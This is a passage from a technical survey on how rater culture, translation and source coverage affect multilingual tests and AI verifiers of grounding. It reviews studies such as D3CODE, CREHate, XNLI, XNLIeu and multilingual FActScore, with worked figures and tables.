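Survey researchers use *anchoring vignettes* to get at this remaining difference. A health survey might ask people to rate their own mobility and then that of a few invented people, such as a man who can walk a kilometre but gets out of breath on stairs. Everyone reads the same descriptions, so if respondents in one country rate the invented people as less mobile, researchers infer a stricter standard there and adjust the self-ratings. In a grounding study, the vignettes would be short source-and-sentence pairs that every group labels among its ordinary items. Here is what the model predicts for three such pairs:

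| Anchor | Average impression | "Supported" at cut-off 0 | "Supported" at cut-off 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a large step beyond the source | −0.5 | 31% | 16% |
| Needs a small step | 0.5 | 69% | 50% |
| Nearly a paraphrase | 1.5 | 93% | 84% |

If the second group rates both the anchors and the ordinary items lower than the first group does, its cut-off is probably stricter. If it matches the first group on the anchors but passes fewer ordinary items, the groups probably perceive those items differently, perhaps because of the translation or because one group knows the subject better.

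The method works only if raters apply the same cut-off to anchors and ordinary items, which survey researchers call response consistency. Raters who recognise the anchors as a test and become more careful would break this assumption. Every group must also perceive the anchors alike (vignette equivalence), and a translation can easily prevent that. If the Hindi versions of all the sentences, anchors included, sound slightly more definite than the originals, Hindi raters will see less support for every sentence and will look strict. Anchors about simple matters such as a train timetable reduce this risk, but they are less useful for learning how raters handle implied meaning, where differences between languages seem more likely.

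### The same offensive comments in many countries

Unlike the grounding data sets described earlier, some large annotation studies of offensive language have given the same texts to raters in many countries. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate 4,554 social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". All the comments were in English, which all the participants reported reading and writing well. At least three people from every region rated each comment.

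*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) found significant differences in these ratings between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale starting at 0, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries, 1.13 in Latin America, and 0.80 in both Oceania and the region around China. The largest gap, 0.39 points, is about 0.3 standard deviations of the individual ratings. In the model above, moving the cut-off by that much would lower the share of "supported" labels from 69% to 58%.

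Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language and the other half used their own. Regional differences were smaller with the definition (the F statistic, which compares them with the background variation, was 15.2 instead of 19.0), but they remained highly significant. So written guidelines helped, though much less than in the grounding pilots of Cruz Blandón and colleagues, where the concept was easier to define.

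Participants in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose the option "I do not understand this message" for 6% of comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the region around China. The gap probably reflects differences in how readily people admit to not understanding, or in how much the rater pools guess, since Americans and Australians are unlikely to understand English comments less well than people in China do. Davani and colleagues removed these answers before the main analysis, but the data still include ratings from people who guessed instead of choosing this option. The "unsure" option in *SEAHORSE* could have the same problem.

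*D3CODE* uses English text for all raters, though their first languages differ. An Egyptian participant may rate a comment differently from a British participant because of Egyptian norms, or because an English insult has a different force for someone who learned English as a second language. Reading in a second language also affects how people use rating scales, as respondents tend to give more middle answers and fewer extreme ones when a questionnaire is in English than when it is in their own language.

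Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, come closer to separating culture from language, since their raters all came from English-speaking countries (though many people in Singapore and South Africa have another first language). Their data set, CREHate, has 1,580 posts. Five people from each of Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled each post as hate speech or not, and the majority vote became that country's label. All five countries had the same label for 56.2% of posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain.

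Culture explains less of the disagreement in those figures than it first appears, because any two panels of five will sometimes disagree. When Lee and colleagues drew random panels from the 25 labels on each post, ignoring nationality, the panels agreed 81% of the time, only about two points more than the average for pairs of countries. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of nationality, because the random panels mix people from all five countries and so include some of the cultural disagreement. The agreement between Australia and Britain may be a better baseline for culturally similar panels, and the agreement between Singapore and South Africa is almost ten points lower.

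Part of those ten points may be noise. Raters in Singapore and South Africa were the least consistent among themselves, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34 and 0.35, against 0.41 to 0.46 in the other countries, and an inconsistent panel agrees less with every other panel. The crowdsourcing platform could also explain why Singapore stands apart, since it was the only country whose raters came from Tictag. Platform cannot explain everything, because American raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and British ones from Prolific, and those two countries still agreed more often than random panels did.

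Labels seem to depend on raters' knowledge as well as their norms. Labels from different countries matched on 80.5% of the posts from an older, mostly American collection and on 76.2% of the posts that Lee and colleagues gathered with keywords for groups targeted in the other four countries. Two of the researchers examined 400 disputed posts and found that sarcasm was the most common cause of disagreement. Raters have to recognise sarcasm before they can apply a norm to it, so some of these disagreements are about what the post means.

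In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) asked whether culture still helps predict ratings once age, gender and ethnicity are known. Of 1,062 candidate records on safety data sets, they found only eight that reported both demographics and geography. They assigned each rater to a cultural zone based on the World Values Survey, and adding the zone improved the prediction of ratings in six of the eight sets. On average, it reduced the unexplained variation between raters by 4.64%. *D3CODE* and CREHate are two of the eight sets, so this result is partly a reanalysis of the same ratings.

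CulturalFrames, a data set of generated images, accounts for almost half of that average, with a reduction of 18.5%. The other seven data sets average 2.7%. Each cultural group in CulturalFrames rated its own set of images, so the analysis cannot cleanly separate differences between raters from differences between images.

Saakyan and colleagues also estimate that roughly 10% of items are "culturally sensitive", meaning that exactly one of four broad cultural groups would call them unsafe. The estimate depends on lenient criteria. On graded scales, the method usually counts any rating above the lowest as a vote for "unsafe", so raters who merely avoid the end of the scale can change the result. With the minimum of three votes per group, an item qualifies if two of the three raters in one group object and none of the nine others do. If all raters everywhere had the same 15% chance of objecting,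 about 6% of items would qualify by chance. Most items have more votes than that (at least 24 in *D3CODE*), so chance will account for less than 6% in practice. Still, the estimate falls to about 3% under a stricter probability cut-off.

Harzing varied the language while keeping the raters' country fixed, but none of these studies does. They are evidence about national background among people who read English, and a Hindi-language check used by Hindi speakers could behave differently.

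### From offence to accuracy

Offensiveness is a moral judgement, and Davani and colleagues found that participants' concern for care and purity explained part of the regional differences. Moral concerns such as purity have little to do with whether a passage supports a sentence. Norms probably influence honesty tests more, since cultures differ in what they count as a lie. The results that could carry over to grounding concern local knowledge, reluctance to admit confusion, and where raters place a cut-off on an ambiguous scale.

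Ratings of news accuracy are closer to grounding, because they have a right answer. Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, collected 167,725 accuracy ratings from 8,527 people. Each person rated ten true and ten false headlines about COVID-19 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the headlines came from one pool for all countries. In every country, people rated the true headlines as more accurate than the false ones. Belief in the true headlines varied little between countries, but belief in the false ones varied widely and was more than twice as high in India as in the United Kingdom.

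A more lenient cut-off alone cannot explain this pattern, because it would raise belief in both true and false headlines. Indian participants must also have found the two kinds harder to tell apart. Knowledge, trust in the media and exposure to particular rumours could all contribute, and a grounding task reduces their influence by giving the rater the evidence. Arechar and colleagues also found that, in almost every country, averaging 15 people's ratings was enough to rank a true headline above a false one more than 90% of the time. The ranking of headlines was therefore far more consistent across countries than the level of belief, and a fixed cut-off on the scale would accept more false headlines in India than in Britain.

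Gehle, Schemer and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?*, measured discrimination and cut-off separately. They asked 19,037 people in 19 countries to judge ten statements about Russia's war against Ukraine. Discrimination, measured as AUROC, ranged only from 0.56 in Greece to 0.63 in Switzerland. The tendency to accept or reject statements varied more, and it depended on which side a statement favoured. People in most countries were particularly sceptical of claims that favoured Russia, but Greeks and Serbs were the least sceptical of these claims. So a country's cut-off may vary by subject, and anchors about train timetables might give the wrong correction for sentences about a war.

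Country accounted for about 1% of the remaining variation in both measures after the analysis controlled for news habits and attitudes. With only ten statements per person, individual scores are very noisy, so country's share looks smaller than it would with a longer test.

In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of 67 articles with participants from 40 countries, Pfänder and Altay (2025) compared American samples with all the others. The Americans were somewhat better at telling true from false news, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.02 to 0.44), but no more sceptical overall (a difference of 0.04, −0.12 to 0.19). This is only weak evidence against large national differences in the cut-off, because just 6% of participants came from Asia and 2% from Africa, and pooling every other country hides any differences among them.

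The response format made more of a difference. Scepticism was 0.29 standard deviations higher in studies with a four-point scale than in those with a yes-or-no question, and 0.50 higher than in those with a seven-point scale. These comparisons are between different studies, so other things differed too. But a team that gave its French raters a yes-or-no question and its German raters a four-point scale could easily mistake the effect of the scale for a national habit.

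### Individuals and countries

One reasonable objection is that nationality is the wrong thing to look at. Davani and colleagues report that differences between individuals account for 39.5% of the variance in the *D3CODE* ratings, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. A participant's concern for care relative to the national average predicted the ratings, while the national average had no significant effect. Recruiting raters by country therefore seems a clumsy way to represent different views.

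Saakyan and colleagues accept that individual values and rating behaviour predict labels better than broad demographics do. They defend using country because measuring everyone's values is expensive, while country is a cheap proxy that adds some information. A better reason is that individual differences partly cancel when researchers average over many people, but a difference shared by a whole country does not. In an average over *n* raters from one country, the individual part shrinks to 39.5/*n*, while the 3.6% for country and region does not shrink.

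| Raters from one country | Individual part | Country and region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.5 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 13.2 | 3.6 |
| 11 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

With three raters, individual differences affect the labels more than country does. With a hundred, individual differences nearly average out, leaving mostly the country's tendency, which a verifier tuned on those labels would learn. These figures come from offensiveness ratings, and country differences are probably smaller for grounding, which depends little on norms. Individual differences may not shrink as much, because some of them come from habit. Response styles are fairly stable traits, according to longitudinal research cited in *Subjective data, objective data and the role of bias in predictive modelling*.

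Averaging labels evens out individual rating habits only if the labels come from enough different people. Ten thousand labels from two annotators still reflect those two people's habits. In the data of Cruz Blandón and colleagues, most sentences have a single label, so if a few people did most of the labelling in each language, an apparent difference in strictness between Hindi and French could easily be due to those particular people. Giving every annotator the same thirty or so anchor items would help to expose this, and would measure each person's cut-off directly instead of inferring it from nationality.

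## What does translation do to test sets and to the models that judge?

Recruiting and training annotators in every language is expensive, so most multilingual test sets start from an English one. Developers translate the items and keep the English labels, assuming that whatever follows from a source in English still follows from it after translation. This is usually true, but translation sometimes changes which label is right. It also changes how closely a claim's wording matches its source, which verifiers rely on.

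### How one English test came to cover fifteen languages

The best-known example is the natural language inference test in *XNLI* (2018). For each English premise, crowdworkers wrote one hypothesis that the premise entails, one that it contradicts and one that it leaves open (neutral). This gave 7,500 pairs from ten kinds of text. Professional translators then translated the pairs into 14 other languages, including French, Hindi, Swahili and Urdu, for a total of 112,500 pairs including the English. They translated premises and hypotheses separately, and every translated pair kept the label of its English original. According to *Myanmar XNLI* (2025), the release also included machine-translated training data in the same languages.

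The XNLI team had good reasons to translate its test set. If people in each country had written their own hypotheses, they might have understood the instructions differently, and the test would have varied for reasons unrelated to the models. Translation also lets researchers mix languages, for instance by pairing an Arabic premise with a French hypothesis. The team acknowledged that translation might change the relation between the premise and the hypothesis.

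An invented pair shows what separate translation does to the wording.

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Hypothesis words also in the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| English original | Maria bought a car before she started her new job. | Maria bought a car. | 4 of 4 |
| Spanish, translated separately | María se compró un coche antes de empezar en su nuevo trabajo. | María adquirió un automóvil. | 2 of 4 |
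| Machine-translated back into English | Maria bought herself a car before starting her new job. | Maria acquired an automobile. | 1 of 4 |

The hypothesis follows from the premise in every row, and every translation is correct. A translator who saw both sentences would probably have used the same verb and the same word for "car" in each, but one who sees only one sentence has no reason to match the other. Crowdworkers often write an entailed hypothesis by deleting part of the premise, so models trained on English pairs learn to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. Translating the sentences separately can leave them with fewer shared words, even though the hypothesis still follows from the premise.

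### The missing entailments

Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020), in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, measured the damage translation does. They trained two models on the inference task using MultiNLI, a large collection of English sentence pairs. One was RoBERTa, which reads English, and the other was XLM-R, which had already learned from text in 100 languages. They then tested the models on XNLI, either by machine-translating the items into English for either model, as people do when they run an English verifier on foreign answers, or by giving XLM-R alone the items in the target language.

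A third of the XNLI pairs in every language are entailments. XLM-R predicted entailment for 32.4% of the English originals but only 27.0% of the pairs in the other 14 languages, where it called too many pairs neutral. In a grounding check, where entailment means "supported", this error lowers specificity. A model that predicts entailment for 27.0% of pairs when the true share is 33.3% can pass at most 81% of the supported statements, even if it never passes an unsupported one. In English the maximum was 97%.

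To find out whether the language or the translation was responsible, Artetxe and colleagues machine-translated every premise and hypothesis in the English training set into Spanish or Finnish and then back into English. The number of examples and the labels stayed the same, but the wording had been through translation, like that of the test items. When the test items were machine translations into English, RoBERTa's average accuracy rose 4.6 points, from 77.7% to 82.3%. The gain was about 7 points for Hindi and Urdu and under 3 for Spanish. With test items in the target language, XLM-R gained about 2 points.

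XLM-R scored 80.5% on test items machine-translated into English when it was trained on machine-translated Finnish, but only 77.9% when it was trained on original English. Training in a different language from the test items lowered the score less than training on original text when the test items were translated.

To build a test set that nobody had translated, Artetxe and colleagues then collected premises from five Spanish websites, and native speakers wrote 2,490 hypotheses for them. On these items, XLM-R scored 81.0% after training on original English and between 80.8% and 81.4% after training on translated text. Repeated runs differ by about 0.3 points, so training on translated text gave no clear gain. Professional translators also translated the Spanish items into English, and on that version translated training text helped again, by about 1 point for XLM-R and nearly 2 for RoBERTa.

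The researchers also tried a simpler fix. Without changing the training, they shifted XLM-R's cut-offs in each language until it predicted each label a third of the time, which raised its average accuracy from 81.0% to 82.4%. A real user does not know the right proportions, but the result suggests that more than half of the gain from retraining came from better cut-offs. The model could still rank the translated pairs fairly well, but the cut-off it had learned on English originals was too strict for them.

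However, training on back-translated text can also make a model less accurate. On an English stress test, it raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 64.9% to 80.6% on items with misleading word overlap, but lowered it from 72.9% to 56.6% on antonyms and from 65.7% to 57.2% on numerical reasoning. A grounding check has to catch errors such as "rose" for "fell" or 15 for 50, so retraining a verifier this way could raise its XNLI score but make it worse at checking grounding.

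Much of the trouble seems to come from translating the two texts separately. Artetxe and colleagues repeated the experiment on two question-answering tests whose translators had seen the relevant passage alongside the question. When the models were given these tests in the target language, training on translated text helped little or not at all.

### How much of the language gap is a translation gap?

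Researchers usually read the difference between a model's English score and its Spanish score on XNLI as the cost of moving to Spanish. But the English items are originals and the Spanish ones are translations, so the difference includes the cost of translation too. The Spanish-written test set makes it possible to separate the two, at least roughly. These are XLM-R's scores after training on original English:

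| Items | In English | In Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Written in English (XNLI) | 90.5% | 85.5% |
| Written in Spanish | 77.5% | 81.0% |

On the items written in English, the model does 5 points worse in Spanish. On the items written in Spanish it does 3.5 points worse in English, the language of its training data. Suppose that translation costs *T* points in either direction, that reading Spanish costs *L* points, and that the two simply add. Then

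*T* + *L* = 5.0 and *T* − *L* = 3.5,

so *T* is about 4.3 points and *L* about 0.8. On these assumptions, most of the apparent Spanish gap is a translation gap. The items written in Spanish are also harder in both languages, but that does not affect the calculation, because each difference compares versions of the same items.

Spanish is an easy case because models have seen a lot of it. For Urdu or Swahili, the language itself surely lowers scores more. Across all 14 translated languages, XLM-R's gap to English was 10.0 points after training on original English and 7.3 after training on machine-translated Finnish, which is not a test language. At least a quarter of the gap therefore had little to do with how well the model knew those languages.

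In *Towards Debiasing Translation Artifacts*, Dutta Chowdhury, Jalota and colleagues (2022) machine-translated English inference pairs into German and back, each sentence separately, so that every model was trained and tested in English. A simple classifier scored 65.6% with original text and 58.4% when both its training and test text were back-translated. This complicates the account of Artetxe and colleagues, who attribute most of the harm to a mismatch between training and test text, because here the two matched and accuracy still fell. Back-translation apparently loses some information about the relation between the sentences. The models were small and used a tenth of the available training data, so stronger ones might lose less accuracy.

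Translated text also differs detectably from original text. Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues trained classifiers to tell translated sentences from original ones in English, German and Spanish, and the best was right 79% to 86% of the time. Linguists call these differences translationese. Translators tend to simplify, choose conventional phrasing, keep traces of the source language and spell out what the original only implied. Spelling out implications could matter a good deal for grounding, because the translation then directly supports statements that a reader of the original would have to infer.

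### A test written in Basque

Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues (2024), in *XNLIeu*, extended XNLI to Basque, a language with far less training text than Spanish. They machine-translated the English items and hired professionals to correct the translations. They also built a small native test set of 621 pairs by taking 207 sentences from recent Basque news and asking Basque speakers to write an entailed, a neutral and a contradictory hypothesis for each.

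Models that had learned the task from examples scored 7 to 12 points lower on the native set than on the corrected translations. The best of them, a version of XLM-R, scored 83.8% on the translations and 76.4% on the native set. The two sets differ in more than translation, so the gap doesn't establish that translation inflates scores. The Basque writers had instructions to avoid shortcuts such as using a negation for every contradiction, and many of their sentences mention Basque culture. An English test written with the same care might have produced a similar drop.

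The best model's errors fit that explanation. Its F1 score for entailment, which combines how many entailments it finds with how many of its entailment verdicts are right, was 83.0 on the corrected translations and 71.2 on the native set. The scores for contradiction and neutral pairs fell by only about 7 points. In the translated set, entailed hypotheses still shared more words with their premises than other hypotheses did, while in the native set contradictions shared about as many as entailed hypotheses. A verifier that relies on shared words will pass false statements that reuse the source's vocabulary, as many unsupported statements in real summaries do.

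Comparing two ways of training is more informative than the drop, because both kinds of model are tested on the same items. Models trained on MultiNLI machine-translated into Basque did better than models trained on English, but their advantage was about 2 points smaller on the native set than on the translated one. This agrees with Artetxe and colleagues' explanation that translated training text helps partly because the test text is translated too.

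Whether a test set is translated or written natively can even change which training language looks best. Heredia and colleagues trained a smaller XLM-R in each of the 15 XNLI languages. On the corrected translations, the models trained in Arabic and German scored highest, at 73.9%, and the English one scored 73.4%. On the native set, the English model led with 65.3%, while the Arabic one scored 61.9%. With 621 items, chance could account for part of that difference, but a developer who relied on the translated set would have had no reason to choose English.

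### Do the labels survive?

When translation removes words that a premise and hypothesis share, the pair becomes harder for a model, but its label stays correct. It is worse when translation changes how the hypothesis relates to the premise, because the label is then wrong.

Heredia and colleagues found many such cases by comparing the raw machine translation with the corrected one. "No, I live off campus" had become "I don't live off campus" in Basque, and "I was still scared" had become "I am still scared". Most often, an entailment or a contradiction turned into a neutral pair. XLM-R trained on English scored 81.1% on the corrected items and 75.4% on the uncorrected ones. Heredia and colleagues examined only items that a model got right in one version and wrong in the other, so their analysis shows what kinds of errors translation introduced but not what share of labels changed.

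Human translators can make a label wrong even when they translate each sentence correctly. If the invented premise were about "the doctor" instead of Maria, a Spanish translator would have to choose the doctor's gender. One translator might write *la doctora* in the premise and another *el médico* in the hypothesis. The pair would then seem to be about two people, and a Spanish reader could reasonably label it neutral.

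Upadhyay and Upadhya (2023), in *XNLI 2.0*, report considerable mistranslation in XNLI's professionally translated test items. They replaced all 14 translated versions with new ones from Google Translate and retested the same English-trained model. Its average accuracy over the 15 languages rose from 73.1% to 76.6%. In Urdu it rose from 65.0% to 73.7%, which cut the gap with English by nearly half, from 18.7 points to 10.0.

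Upadhyay and Upadhya attribute the improvement to more accurate translation. Another explanation is that a machine translates the same English phrase in much the same way each time, which restores the word overlap that separate human translations had removed. Artetxe and colleagues saw a hint of this when the machine-translated English version of their Spanish test was slightly easier for the models than the human translation. The accuracy figures alone aren't enough to decide between these explanations, but native speakers could do so by labelling a sample of both Urdu versions without seeing the English labels.

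The English labels may also be wrong. Four other people labelled each English pair in XNLI, but Artetxe and colleagues found in the data that the official label is always the original one, even when the other four disagreed with it. Any disputed English label is therefore used in all 15 languages. Translated questions for testing truthfulness carry a similar risk, since their answer keys also come from English.

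### What carries over to newer models

Most of these experiments used models trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled English inference pairs, which taught them to rely on shared words. Language models that follow a prompt have not had that training. Heredia and colleagues tested three such models of about 7 billion parameters, and their scores hardly differed between the corrected translations (48% to 51%) and the native Basque set (47% to 53%). The researchers conclude that models without task-specific training do not have this bias. That may be right, but guessing gives 33%, and models that score this low have little room to drop even if they do have the bias.

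The strongest models of 2026 are far better at this task than those three, and the word-overlap problem is probably smaller for them. But entailment models trained on labelled pairs are still used as verifiers, and the 2020 results apply directly to those models.

Wrong labels matter more as models improve. If translation made 5% of the Hindi labels wrong, a model with perfect understanding would score 100% in English and 95% in Hindi, and the difference would look like a weakness in Hindi. A weak model makes so many errors of its own that the same 5% is hard to notice.

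### Do AI judges prefer machine-translated text?

Translation can also bias AI judges, which often compare two answers and choose the better one. In *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that these judges favour machine-translated text over text written by humans, most of all in low-resource languages.

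Their main test covers 30 languages, ten each with high, medium and low resources, and 200 items per language. The texts come from Belebele, a reading-comprehension test in 122 language variants. For each item, the judge sees a human text and a version of it that a translation model has put into another language and back. The two differ in length by at most 5%. The judge compares them twice, with the order reversed the second time, because many judges favour whichever answer comes first. The bias score is

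*S* = (items on which the judge chooses the machine text in both orders) / (items on which it makes the same choice in both orders).

If a judge is consistent on 160 of 200 items and chooses the machine text on 40 of those, *S* is 0.25.

A judge that chose at random would score about 0.5 on this scale, because half of its consistent choices, those where it picked the same text twice, would favour the machine. Only a score above 0.5 shows a preference for machine text. In the detailed results for Qwen3, the open model that Zhang and colleagues used as their base judge, every language scores below 0.5, meaning the judge chose the human text more often. Its preference for human text was much weaker in some low-resource languages. The Belebele averages are 0.081 for high-resource languages, 0.091 for medium and 0.126 for low. On Aya, a collection of instructions and answers, they are 0.091, 0.111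 and 0.272, with a maximum of 0.472 in Yoruba.

Those scores also come from a condition in which the machine text contains a deliberate error, so a judge may choose that text because it missed the error rather than because it prefers the style. A judge that reads Yoruba badly will therefore drift towards 0.5 even if it has no preference for translated prose. In two of the three published examples of this condition, a Chinese answer about cooking oil and a Chinese news summary, the "machine" version repeats the human wording and changes only the words that make it false. If many items look like that, the scores mostly measure how well the judge notices errors. A second condition, in which both texts are correct, is a much better test of preference.

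GPT-4o showed the same pattern across the 30 languages, with little bias in high-resource languages and considerably more in low-resource ones. The claim that the problem is worse in languages with fewer resources seems well supported, but it is less clear whether the cause is a preference for translationese or poor comprehension.

Zhang and colleagues propose two causes. The first is closeness to English, since the machine version won more often when its representation inside the model was closer than the human version's to the average for English text. The second is predictability, since the machine texts that won tended to be easier for the model to predict, given the English translation, than their human counterparts. Both findings are correlations. A clumsy or unusual human text would also be further from English and harder to predict, and a judge might mark it down for good reasons.

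They also trained a judge to keep these two signals apart from the information it uses for its verdict. On Belebele, this cut the average score from 0.074 to 0.012 in high-resource languages, compared with ordinary training. In low-resource languages it went only from 0.117 to 0.097. So the signals do seem to have some causal role, but the remedy did least where the bias was greatest. (Zhang and colleagues describe the low-resource improvement as the strongest, which does not match these figures.)

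The human texts are also a problem. Belebele has the same passages and questions in every language, so in nearly every language the "human-authored" text must be a translation, almost certainly from English. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in their appendix, where they describe the human text as an "original human-authored or high-quality translated reference". The Belebele part of the study therefore compares human translations with machine paraphrases of human translations. It doesn't include, for example, any text originally written in Zulu by a Zulu speaker.

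This could bias the result in either direction. Human translations also contain some translationese, so a judge that favors English-like text might treat native writing worse than the Belebele scores suggest. But if the human translation is bad, the judge may be right to choose the machine version. Church (2025), in *Comparable Corpora*, cites an audit that found serious problems in four African languages in FLORES, a widely used set of translated sentences. Some of the Hausa was incoherent, and a common cause was that the supposed human translations had come from Google Translate. Zhang and colleagues also used Aya and a set of news summaries, which are not parallel sets, so more of the human texts in them were probably written in the language itself. Scores rise in low-resource languages on those sets too, so Belebele's translations are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

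If a judge model gives higher scores to text that sounds translated, a developer using it to compare the grounding of two Amharic summarizers will tend to pick the one that writes like a translation, even when the other is just as faithful to its sources.

### Parallel or native test sets?

Parallel test sets give every language the same items, so score differences cannot come from easier questions in one language, as they probably did in the native data of Cruz Blandón and colleagues. But parallel sets contain translated text and usually cover English topics. Church argues that languages differ even in which concepts are worth naming, and that much work treats English as a universal structure for which other languages merely provide labels. The Basque writers' most frequent words included "in Basque" and "from Bilbao", which a translated American test would rarely contain.

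AI judges' scores on translated and native tests are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues ran several judges on M-RewardBench, an English test translated into 23 languages, and on MM-Eval, which favours material from native speakers of 18 languages. GPT-4o scored 85.8% on the translated test and 71.9% on the native one, while the small open model Qwen3-4B scored 85.1% and 80.9%. The two judges are nearly equal on the translated test and 9 points apart on the native one. About two thirds of that gap comes from MM-Eval's reasoning questions, where GPT-4o scored 55% and Qwen3-4B 84%. Qwen3 is probably just better at reasoning problems, and the native origin of the text may have little to do with the gap, so it is not strong evidence that translated tests hide important differences.

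Artetxe and colleagues recommend three ways to make tests comparable across English and other languages. Developers can write original items in every language, write them in a language other than English and then translate them, or translate whole documents so that related sentences keep related wording. For a grounding check, the third option means that the same translator should see the source and the answer together. This option is the cheapest and avoids much of the loss of shared wording that separate translation causes, but the topics still come from English.

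Researchers can learn more by writing items in both languages and translating in both directions. A team comparing English and Hindi could write 500 source-and-answer pairs in each language and translate each set into the other. The calculation that separated *T* from *L* for Spanish would then separate the effect of translation from the effect of Hindi, and the original Hindi items would show how the check performs on text that Hindi speakers actually write. Native speakers should also relabel a sample of the translated items without seeing the original labels. If 10 of 200 labels changed, translation and ordinary disagreement together would affect about 5% of items, with an uncertainty range of roughly 3% to 9%. A gap between languages smaller than that would be too small to attribute to the verifier.

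## Do verifiers that compare an answer with its source work as well outside English?

A long answer usually mixes well-supported claims with unsupported ones, so verifiers for long answers split the answer into single claims, search for passages relevant to each one, compare the claim with those passages, and apply a threshold to reach a verdict. A new language can cause errors at every step.

FActScore, an influential English method from 2023, checks biographies against Wikipedia. A language model splits the biography into claims, a search program selects passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and another model labels each claim as supported or not. The score is the share of claims labeled as supported. Despite its name, FActScore is a grounding check. People use it as a stand-in for factuality, which works only if Wikipedia covers the person well.

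### Where the steps fail

*An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Vu, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tested each step in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, two leading models of the time, each wrote 100 biographies per language, and two native speakers of each language labelled the claims.

Splitting the text into claims is the simplest step, but GPT-3.5 made 0.25 errors per sentence in Spanish and 0.58 in Bengali. Leaving two facts in one claim does little harm, but when the model invents a claim, the verifier lowers the biography's score for something that isn't in it. GPT-3.5 invented 19 claims from 175 Bengali sentences and none from 192 Spanish ones. GPT-4 made far fewer errors (0.08 per sentence in Spanish, 0.14 in Bengali), and a small open model fine-tuned on machine-translated examples did about equally well in all three languages. Better models or training can therefore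 largely fix this step.

How well the search step works outside English depends on the method. One program that compares learned representations of meaning found 67.7% of the relevant passages in English but 51.2% in Bengali. BM25, an older method that matches words, found 67.0% in English and 61.8% in Bengali. When the search misses the relevant passage, a supported claim looks unsupported.

In the comparison step, Gemini Pro passed fewer claims than the native speakers in every language, and GPT-4 passed more. For two weaker models, strictness also varied by language. Mistral passed about the right share of claims in Spanish and Arabic but far too few in Bengali. GPT-3.5 passed too many in Spanish and Arabic and about the right share in Bengali. Its Bengali share was about right only because its errors cancelled out, since its verdicts on individual claims were less accurate there than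 in Spanish.

Vu and colleagues also examined 60 of GPT-4's disagreements with native speakers in each language. In 29 of the Spanish cases and 40 of the Bengali ones, the claim was true but missing from the Wikipedia page, and GPT-4 had apparently accepted it from memory. Accepting such a claim is an error in a grounding check, and the error was more common in Bengali, which had the least source material.

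### Why a small Wikipedia makes true claims look unsupported

Suppose a biography makes 20 claims, all of them true. The English page on the person mentions 18 of them and the shorter Bengali page 12. A perfect verifier will report 90% support with the English page and 60% with the Bengali one. Every one of those verdicts is correct as a grounding label, but anyone who reads "unsupported" as "false" will conclude that the biography is much less accurate than it is. If the page never supports a false claim, then

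share supported = share true × share of true claims that the page covers.

Vu and colleagues had native speakers check a smaller set of 32 biographies per language against several sources. The checkers found that 97.3% of the claims in GPT-4's Spanish biographies and 97.5% in its Bengali ones were true when they used the whole internet. When they used one Wikipedia page in the same language, they found support for 88.4% of the Spanish claims and 61.2% of the Bengali ones. GPT-4 was about equally accurate in both languages, but checking against Wikipedia made it look 27 points less accurate in Bengali than in Spanish. By the formula, the Spanish pages covered about 91% of the true claims and the Bengali pages about 63%.

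The same set shows which step loses the most accuracy. The table gives the share of correct verdicts on Gemini's biographies, counting a verdict as correct if it matches the native speakers' internet-based label.

| Who checked, and with what | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers, one Wikipedia page | 91.9% | 90.8% | 74.1% |
| Gemini, 8 passages from that page | 74.3% | 77.9% | 60.6% |
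| Gemini, 20 passages from that page | 77.3% | 79.9% | 69.1% |
| Gemini, web search | 83.2% | 80.3% | 86.8% |

In Bengali, the source is the main problem. The score fell 26 points even when native speakers checked claims against the page, and another 13.5 when Gemini replaced them. In Spanish, the source accounted for a drop of 8 points and the automatic steps for 18. The 13.5-point drop slightly understates Gemini's difficulty in Bengali, because a page that supports fewer claims leaves fewer for it to miss. With 8 passages, Gemini passed 24% fewer claims than native speakers did in Bengali and 16% fewer in Spanish. With 20 passages, the gaps were 9% and 11%, so Gemini's extra difficulty in Bengali probably came from the search rather than from reading the language.

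Gemini was more accurate with web search than with Wikipedia passages in all three languages, and the gain was largest in Bengali. Adding background text that GPT-4 wrote from memory to the Wikipedia passages worked better still in Spanish (84.6%) and Arabic (83.6%), but much worse than web search in Bengali (74.8%). Most of the claims are true, though, so plain accuracy is misleading here. Vu and colleagues' counts of right and wrong verdicts allow a fairer comparison of Wikipedia with the web:

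| Language and source | True claims passed | False claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, Wikipedia (8 passages) | 73% | 82% | 78% |
| Spanish, web | 89% | 55% | 72% |
| Arabic, Wikipedia (8 passages) | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Arabic, web | 88% | 63% | 75% |
| Bengali, Wikipedia (8 passages) | 53% | 97% | 75% |
| Bengali, web | 88% | 81% | 85% |

Gemini accepted more claims in every language when it searched the web instead of Wikipedia. This was a clear improvement in Bengali, where it had rejected almost half of the true claims when using Wikipedia. In Spanish and Arabic, it accepted many more false claims, and balanced accuracy fell. A developer who wants to catch false statements might reasonably choose the web for Bengali and Wikipedia for Spanish.

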